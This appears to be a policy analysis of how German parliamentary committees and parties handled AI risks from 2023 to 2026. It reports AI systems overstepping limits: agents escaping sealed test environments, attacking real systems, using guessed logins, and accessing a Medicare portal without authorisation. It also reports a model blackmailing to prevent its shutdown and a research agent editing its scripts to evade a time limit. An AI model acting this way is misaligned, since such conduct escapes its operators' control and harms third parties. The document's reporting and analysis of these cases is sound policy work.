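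Sombetzki (2026), the Left's expert, concentrated on the state's own use of AI. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, she objected to the government's plan for a new chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise high-risk systems in policing, asylum, border control and the courts. The chamber's members were to be the agency's president and two vice-presidents. She doubted that it would be independent, since the federal government makes the final decision on these appointments. She also doubted its expertise, because one vice-president was responsible only for energy. She preferred the data protection authorities, whose federal commissioner the Bundestag elects directly.

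She also called for a compulsory public register of the AI systems that federal authorities use, and for an advisory council with members from civil society. Each register entry would explain what problem the system is meant to solve, how it affects fundamental rights and who is responsible for it. The study commission had likewise been interested in whether people can check a machine's recommendation. Sombetzki argued for the register on grounds of transparency and democratic accountability, but it could also help somewhat against loss of control, since nobody can switch off a faulty system without knowing that it is running.

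Business and the security authorities had other priorities. Kilian's association, the KI Bundesverband, commented on an earlier draft in *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It welcomed a central contact point for companies and asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy. In its *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), the BSI described the law as an important step, but only the beginning of a lasting effort to address security as AI develops. It also wanted supervision under the new law to fit with supervision under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

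These experts had good reason to focus on national supervision, rights and costs, because the bill covered little else. Germany had also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to set up their supervision. Sombetzki pointed out that the Act's bans on certain AI practices had applied since February 2025 but were not effectively enforced in Germany, because no authority existed to receive complaints.

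Still, Germany has some influence over how the AI Office works, because it has a seat on the board through which member states advise the Commission. Members of the Bundestag could have asked what the government wanted from the AI Office, or whether the BSI should be able to test the largest models itself. They may have done so, but written statements, which at least six of the other experts also sent, can't show what was said in the session. The bill was due for its final vote on the evening of 11 June, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026).

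### Biological weapons on the programme

TAB wrote a working report on AI, biotechnology and the proliferation of biological weapons at the defence committee's request. The research committee, which oversees technology assessment, put the results on the agenda of a ninety-minute public session in July. The programme, the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), contains two guiding questions.

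One question was whether AI and biotechnology together could make new kinds of biological weapons possible, or make such weapons easier to produce and use in practice. The other was how to reduce possible risks from different actors, nationally and internationally, without disproportionately restricting opportunities for innovation.

New kinds of weapon would mainly strengthen those who already have laboratories and trained staff, especially states, and arms control is a natural answer to that danger. Easier production is a rather different danger because it would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. It calls for checks on the companies that supply materials and AI models.

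TAB's project leader, Harald König, had ten minutes to introduce the subject and summarise the results. Armin Grunwald, the head of TAB, was then to moderate a seventy-minute discussion between members and five specialists.

| Speaker | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Wölfel | Head of the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology | Biological weapons between theory and practice |
| Jasper Götting | Head of AI research at SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation | Security-relevant knowledge and the help AI models give to different actors |
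| Lukas Milles | Head of a research group on biomolecular design in Munich | What AI-based protein design can do at present, and for whom |
| Janika Schmitt | Technical head of DNA synthesis screening at Sentinel Bio, a US biosecurity organisation | Ways to reduce biosecurity risks from AI |
| Una Jakob | Head of a research group on biological and chemical disarmament at PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt | International security and the non-proliferation of biological weapons |

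The programme does not link any of them to a party. Most of them worked professionally on biological threats, which sets this session apart from the earlier ones.

The programme lists only TAB's questions, so readers cannot tell from it how serious TAB considered the danger or which policies it favoured. The subjects in the table do match the main points specialists dispute, and they help explain why the committee wanted to hear from such different people.

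Sceptics of the claim that AI makes bioweapons easier to build usually point to the gap between theory and practice, which was Wölfel's subject. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a chatbot that repeats textbook knowledge would give an attacker little help.

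The reply is that AI models can now also pass on some of the skill, by helping a user work out why something has gone wrong. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published a test of practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 model, which much stronger models have since overtaken, answered about 44 per cent correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities. This is strong evidence that models can give expert advice, but a written test cannot show whether a beginner who follows that advice would succeed in a laboratory. Götting may have relied on other evidence in Berlin.

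Protein design, Milles's subject, involves different software. Scientists use specialised AI models to design new proteins, for instance for medicines. The words "for whom" in the talk's title matter because a tool that only experts can use well adds fewer possible attackers. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover general-purpose models, so a specialised design tool would probably fall outside them, however capable it was.

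Schmitt's field offers a protection that does not depend on controlling AI models. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an ordered sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks work the same way even if the customer used a small model on a private computer, which Weßels had described in 2023 as beyond regulation. But a customer turned away by a careful company can try a careless one, so screening works much better if many countries require it. International rules, Jakob's subject, are weak because the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system.

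The second guiding question included the political condition that protection should not limit innovation disproportionately. Whether a limit is disproportionate depends on how bad the worst case could be. A deliberately released pathogen is among the most common examples of how misuse of AI might threaten humanity's survival, but neither guiding question addressed a threat on that scale. Both concerned weapons controlled by people, so neither covered loss of control over AI.

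Karl Lauterbach (SPD), the committee's chair and a former health minister, was to open the session. In Gaugele's interview *KI kann sehr bald terroristisch nutzbare Substanzen entwickeln*, in the newspaper Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, he warned that AI could very soon develop substances that terrorists could use. His tone was much more urgent than that of the guiding questions, though he was speaking to a newspaper, not the committee.

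### Agents that left their tests

In 2023 the digital committee asked about AI agents only as an opportunity. By the summer of 2026 there was a practical reason to ask about controlling them. The PRIF Blog's *Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* (2026) describes incidents involving models from three companies. OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during security tests and attacked publicly accessible computer systems. Anthropic's models reached the internet from a supposedly closed test environment, and at least one carried on after finding signs that it was no longer in a simulation. Google's Gemini searched for or guessed login details and used them to enter the systems of real companies, presumably because it still took the situation for a simulation.

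All these systems did things their operators had not intended. Nothing in PRIF's account suggests that the operators were unable to stop them, so the incidents fall short of a full loss of control. They are also not equally worrying. If Gemini really mistook the companies for part of an exercise, clearer information might have kept it within its limits, but the Anthropic model had at least some of that information and continued anyway.

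The PRIF Blog also describes an agent that was researching public health spending in Australia and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This case is perhaps the most instructive because the task was harmless.

PRIF Blog's explanation is that companies deliberately train agents to find their own ways to a goal. If the measure of success captures the goal only partly, a system may satisfy the measure and miss the purpose, like a child who gets good grades by copying the answers. Good behaviour in a test then doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, because the agent has learned to adapt to new conditions. The designers wanted resourceful agents but had not planned or foreseen the particular strategies, which is hard to reconcile with Wachter's image of AI as a mirror of our values. PRIF adds that the consequences could be far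 greater if similar agents ran critical infrastructure or took part in military decisions.

The research committee's discussion was titled "Safety of AI in the age of AI agents". The Bundestag's announcement, *Sicherheit von KI im Zeitalter von KI-Agenten* (2026), gives the date as 9 October but does not name the speakers or who requested the session. It does not confirm that the session took place. No written statements or reports from the session have been found, so it is unclear whether anyone spoke about loss of control or how members responded.

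The committee very likely knew about at least some of the incidents by then. On 25 August the Science Media Center, which puts German journalists in touch with researchers, held a briefing on large language models. According to the transcript, *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), the moderator said that even developers seemed surprised by what their models could do, for example when models bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet unnoticed to solve test tasks.

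The title alone does not make clear what the discussion covered. *Sicherheit* can mean both "safety" and "security", as in Rößner's list of risks in 2023, so the session could have dealt with agents that exceed their instructions, criminals who hijack them, or both. Hausding (2026) reported in *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* that the Greens' motion on limiting the risks of powerful AI systems was up for its first plenary debate five weeks after the listed date.

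## How the parties responded in motions, written questions and plenary debates

The parties chose the subjects of their motions, written questions and plenary debates themselves, so these are better evidence of what they care about than committee sessions, where members mostly reacted to what experts told them. A motion or a minor interpellation comes from a whole parliamentary group, whereas a speech or an interview may express only one member's opinion.

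On 6 July 2023, six weeks after the digital committee's hearing, the plenary debated a motion from the Left on EU rules for generative AI. This was probably Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023), *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* ("Regulating artificial intelligence in a sustainable and socially just way"). They wanted the Bundestag to adopt an opinion under Article 23 of the constitution, which the government must take into account when it negotiates in Brussels. The AI Act was still under negotiation, so this was a practical way to influence it.

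Barbara Lenk answered for the AfD on July 6, 2023. According to an English translation of her speech (Lenk 2023), she accused the Left of hunting "the phantom of an alleged discrimination" by algorithms and said the regulation it wanted would stifle start-ups and smaller firms.

### Thirty questions from the AfD

The AfD sounded quite different two years later, in July 2025, when it put 30 questions to the government about AI systems that act on their own in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025; printed paper 21/823). The group's leaders, Alice Weidel and Tino Chrupalla, signed on its behalf. These were perhaps the most direct written questions about loss of control from any parliamentary group up to then.

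The AfD began by citing two incidents. In tests by the US company Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 had threatened to publish private information about a fictional employee to prevent its own shutdown. The AfD wrote that this happened in 84 per cent of the scenarios. In the other incident, the "AI Scientist", a research program from the Japanese company Sakana AI, had changed its own code to get around a time limit and had restarted itself.

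Both incidents happened, but the AfD's account of them needs some correction. Anthropic's scenario gave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and the 84 per cent is a share of repeated runs of one such scenario. Sakana's program edited the scripts that ran its experiments, but did not change the language model behind it. The incidents are decent evidence that a system may work against a limit its operators have set, which is what matters for loss of control, but weaker evidence of AI that rewrites itself, the subject of about a third of the AfD's questions.

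The group also wrongly assumed that the AI Act typically classes systems that change their own code as high-risk or even prohibited. The Act sorts systems into these classes mainly by what people use them for. The group didn't mention the Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which fit the AfD's worry best.

Its own proposals were moderate. It wanted more public money for AI that is safe by design, better-equipped supervisors, national guidelines on self-modifying systems, and permanent monitoring of effects on fundamental rights, involving independent ethics councils. Some of the questions went much further (see the table below).

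### The government's answer

The Digital Ministry replied within two weeks in the federal government's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025, printed paper 21/968). These exchanges come closest to addressing loss of control.

| The AfD's question | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the government have information about the Claude tests? | Nothing further; it draws on the International AI Safety Report, among other sources |
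| How will it stop models already in use from becoming uncontrollable by protecting themselves? | The AI Act regulates models, and the government plans no national rules |
| Is it considering a moratorium on AI that could modify itself, until laws and ethical rules exist? | The same answer |
| Will there be a central body to test self-modifying systems, or a special licence for humanlike autonomy? | A law in preparation will settle which authorities supervise AI systems |
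| How will it keep self-modifying systems from affecting critical infrastructure? | The AI Act treats such uses as high-risk and sets strict requirements |
| Will independent ethics commissions analyse the risks before new models get approval? | Models need no approval; providers must notify those with systemic risk, and an EU code of practice provides for external evaluations |

The government had a good legal case. It pointed out that the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, monitors them for unforeseen risks and reports those risks to the member states. A separate German law on the same models would have been legally doubtful, and not very useful because nearly all the leading developers were abroad.

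But the AfD had also asked about a danger, and the government never said whether it thought that danger was real. The International AI Safety Report, which the government cited as a source, discusses loss of control at some length, including the wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is. The government could have said which of these views it found more convincing. It is also a little odd that the government had no further information about the Claude tests, because Anthropic had published a detailed account of them in May.

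The AfD asked about compulsory "sandboxing", which means running experimental systems in a sealed-off environment, to prevent autonomous functions from spreading uncontrollably. The government missed the question altogether and replied that the AI Act regulates *Reallabore*, which are regulatory sandboxes for companies' products. The question turned out to be one of the better ones on the list, because AI agents got out of sealed test environments a year later.

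The group also asked what the government required of the AI projects it funds to prevent self-modifying behaviour. The government answered that most of these projects are research and development and fall under two paragraphs of Article 2 of the AI Act. Those paragraphs largely exempt research, so the Act places hardly any such requirements on most of the projects.

The government reported spending about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects for safe and ethically responsible AI. A further 50 million a year went to five university AI centres that also do such research. The government gave no figures for 2025 and 2026 because the budgets were unfinished. Project funding fell by about a sixth from 2023 to 2024, while chatbots were becoming a mass product. "Safe and ethically responsible" can also cover work on fairness or data protection, so the money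 for keeping capable systems under control may be a small part of the total.

The questions touched on catastrophic misuse only in asking about the darknet, where the Claude model would look for illegal substances. In reply, the government listed criminal law, investigators and international cooperation against illegal trading platforms. Neither side mentioned biological weapons or human extinction.

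### The AfD between control and a national drive

The AfD submitted two more sets of questions on the subject in October 2026. One concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that can quickly find weaknesses in existing code (Bundestag, *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle*, 2026). Attackers could use this ability against hospitals or power grids, which makes it relevant to catastrophic misuse, though defenders can use it to repair software first.

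The other set of questions, described in the Bundestag's *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), concerned the tasks of a new German institute. The government had decided on 8 June 2026 to found it. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would assess risks from AI, examine laws for emergencies and improve exchange with other countries. In 2025 the AfD had asked about a central testing body, and the government had pointed to the supervisory authorities. There is no sign that the AfD's question led to the institute. Asking about the institute's tasks was reasonable. In August, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) still described its scope as unsettled.

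In between, the AfD tabled a motion (paper 21/6354) for what it called a national drive to the top of the digital world. The plenary debated it for an hour on 12 June (Hausding, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*, 2026). All nine members named on the interpellation of 2025 also put their names to the motion, so the contrast between the two papers does not appear to reflect a split between a worried wing of the party and an enthusiastic one. Ruben Rupp and Robin Jünger, the first two names on both papers, spoke in the debate.

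The two positions are partly compatible, since someone can want German AI companies to succeed and also want the state to fund safety research and seal off risky experiments. The companies in the AfD's examples were American and Japanese, so a nationalist party could easily treat loss of control and foreign dependence as a single problem.

They conflict over the more drastic measures. A moratorium, a special licence, or a duty to report for every operator of a self-learning system would also burden German developers, and the start-ups Lenk wanted to protect in 2023 would probably have found the paperwork harder than OpenAI would. The AfD avoided the conflict by only asking about these measures. Asking a question takes an opposition group little effort, and the German opposition asks thousands in each parliament. The interpellation is therefore good evidence that some AfD members were paying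 attention to loss of control, but poor evidence that the party would vote for a pause.

### The Left and the Greens before the summer of 2026

On 17 March 2026, six days before the hearing on the AI Act, the Left tabled a motion on taking the societal risks of AI applications seriously (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, 2026). It began with the spread of these applications into more and more areas. The word "applications" fits the party's earlier interest in how the state and companies use AI on people better than it fits loss of control. The title doesn't exclude catastrophic misuse, though, because a model that helps terrorists is also a societal risk.

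The Greens concentrated on the AI Act. In October 2025, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz et al., 2025) praised the Act as a world-leading legal framework and called on Germany to implement it faster, promote innovation and become less dependent on foreign technology. Faster implementation would do little about the most capable models, which the AI Office supervises.

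On 10 June 2026, the digital committee recommended rejecting the Greens' motion, according to the Bundestag's *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (2026). The next day the Bundestag passed the government's law implementing the AI Act and an accompanying resolution. *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a paper of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, records the decision. CDU/CSU and SPD had enough seats to pass the law without other parties. The law deals mostly with national supervision, so a party's vote on it would be weak evidence of its views on the three kinds of danger.

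On 2 July the Greens tabled another motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* ("Make Europe a location for AI"; Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026). It begins by observing that generative and agentic AI systems are changing business models. The Greens were then presenting AI agents as an economic development, as the digital committee had done in 2023.

### The Greens turn to safety

Within three months, on 25 September, the Bundestag held a topical debate (*Aktuelle Stunde*) on regulating AI at the Greens' request. In this format, members give short speeches on a current issue and take no decision, so a parliamentary group can put a subject on the agenda without winning a vote.

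Members of several parliamentary groups called for more safety and greater independence in AI during the debate, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reported that speakers from several groups thanked the Greens for raising the subject. It introduced the debate with the questions of whether developers in Germany have enough freedom and what has become of the state's promise to protect people.

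Opposition groups seldom get thanks from their rivals, but these thanks may be mostly politeness, and the demands for independence and safety are less closely related than they sound. A German model as capable as the American ones could escape its operators or help an attacker in the same way. Independence would help with safety if it gave German authorities access to models for testing, or a way to keep hospitals and ministries running after switching off an unsafe foreign system. If it only means building similar models faster in Europe, it could reduce safety.

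In late October the Greens followed up with a motion, "Strengthening AI safety – effectively limiting the risks of powerful AI systems" (printed paper 21/8810). The Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026) reports that they asked for stricter safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems. They called on the government to strengthen state control structures and push for binding safety requirements. Two days before that report, *Nach PHP-Sicherheitslücke* (2026), an article on FinanzNachrichten.de, reported that the group also wanted companies and their executives to be liable for serious safety incidents. The headline linked this demand to a security flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites.

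The wording had clearly shifted since the motion of 2 July, from the uses of AI to the capabilities and autonomy of the systems themselves. Worries about loss of control usually start there. The summer's incidents with AI agents are the most likely reason for the shift, although the group may well have been working on the subject before then.

How much the motion would add depends on what "binding" means. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties are already binding, but under the EU's code of practice, companies largely decide how much risk is acceptable. A fixed limit set by the state, such as a ban on releasing a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, would be a real change. Germany would need the EU to agree to such a limit, so a motion asking the government to push for it is the right instrument.

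Liability is a more doubtful remedy for the largest dangers. It works well when a company can foresee a harm, the victims can prove who caused it, and the company can pay. A flaw in widely used software may meet these conditions. An engineered pandemic would probably bankrupt any company before it had compensated the victims, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction. Making executives personally liable helps somewhat, because they could no longer count on the company's limited assets to protect them. But the threat of liability still has to deter them before the disaster, when they may sincerely believe that their model is safe.

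The plenary had thirty minutes to debate the motion on 13 November, after which the motion was due to go to committee (Hausding). It is unclear how the CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD and Left replied, or whether any speaker that day or on 25 September mentioned extinction, superintelligence or a pause in development.

The committee stage may matter more than the half-hour plenary debate. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, a quarter of the lead committee's members can demand a public hearing. The Greens and the Left together hold slightly less than a quarter of the Bundestag's seats, so they would probably need support from the governing parties or the AfD to get one.

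### Parties and kinds of risk

The table separates texts from a whole group from remarks by single members. "None" refers only to the source named in the same entry.

| Group | Existential risk | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing |
| SPD | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing | One member, on workers who trust machines too much: transcript of the 2023 hearing | One member, Lauterbach, on substances terrorists could use: Gaugele's interview |
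| AfD | None: Jünger and colleagues | Group, on uncontrollable models and a moratorium: Jünger and colleagues | Group, on a model that quickly finds security flaws: Bundestag |
| Greens | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing | Group, on increasingly autonomous systems: Bundestag | Group, partly, on liability for serious safety incidents: *Nach PHP-Sicherheitslücke* |
| The Left | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing | One member, partly, on checks before release: transcript of the 2023 hearing | One member, partly, on malicious code: transcript of the 2023 hearing |
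| FDP (until 2025) | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing | None: transcript of the 2023 hearing |
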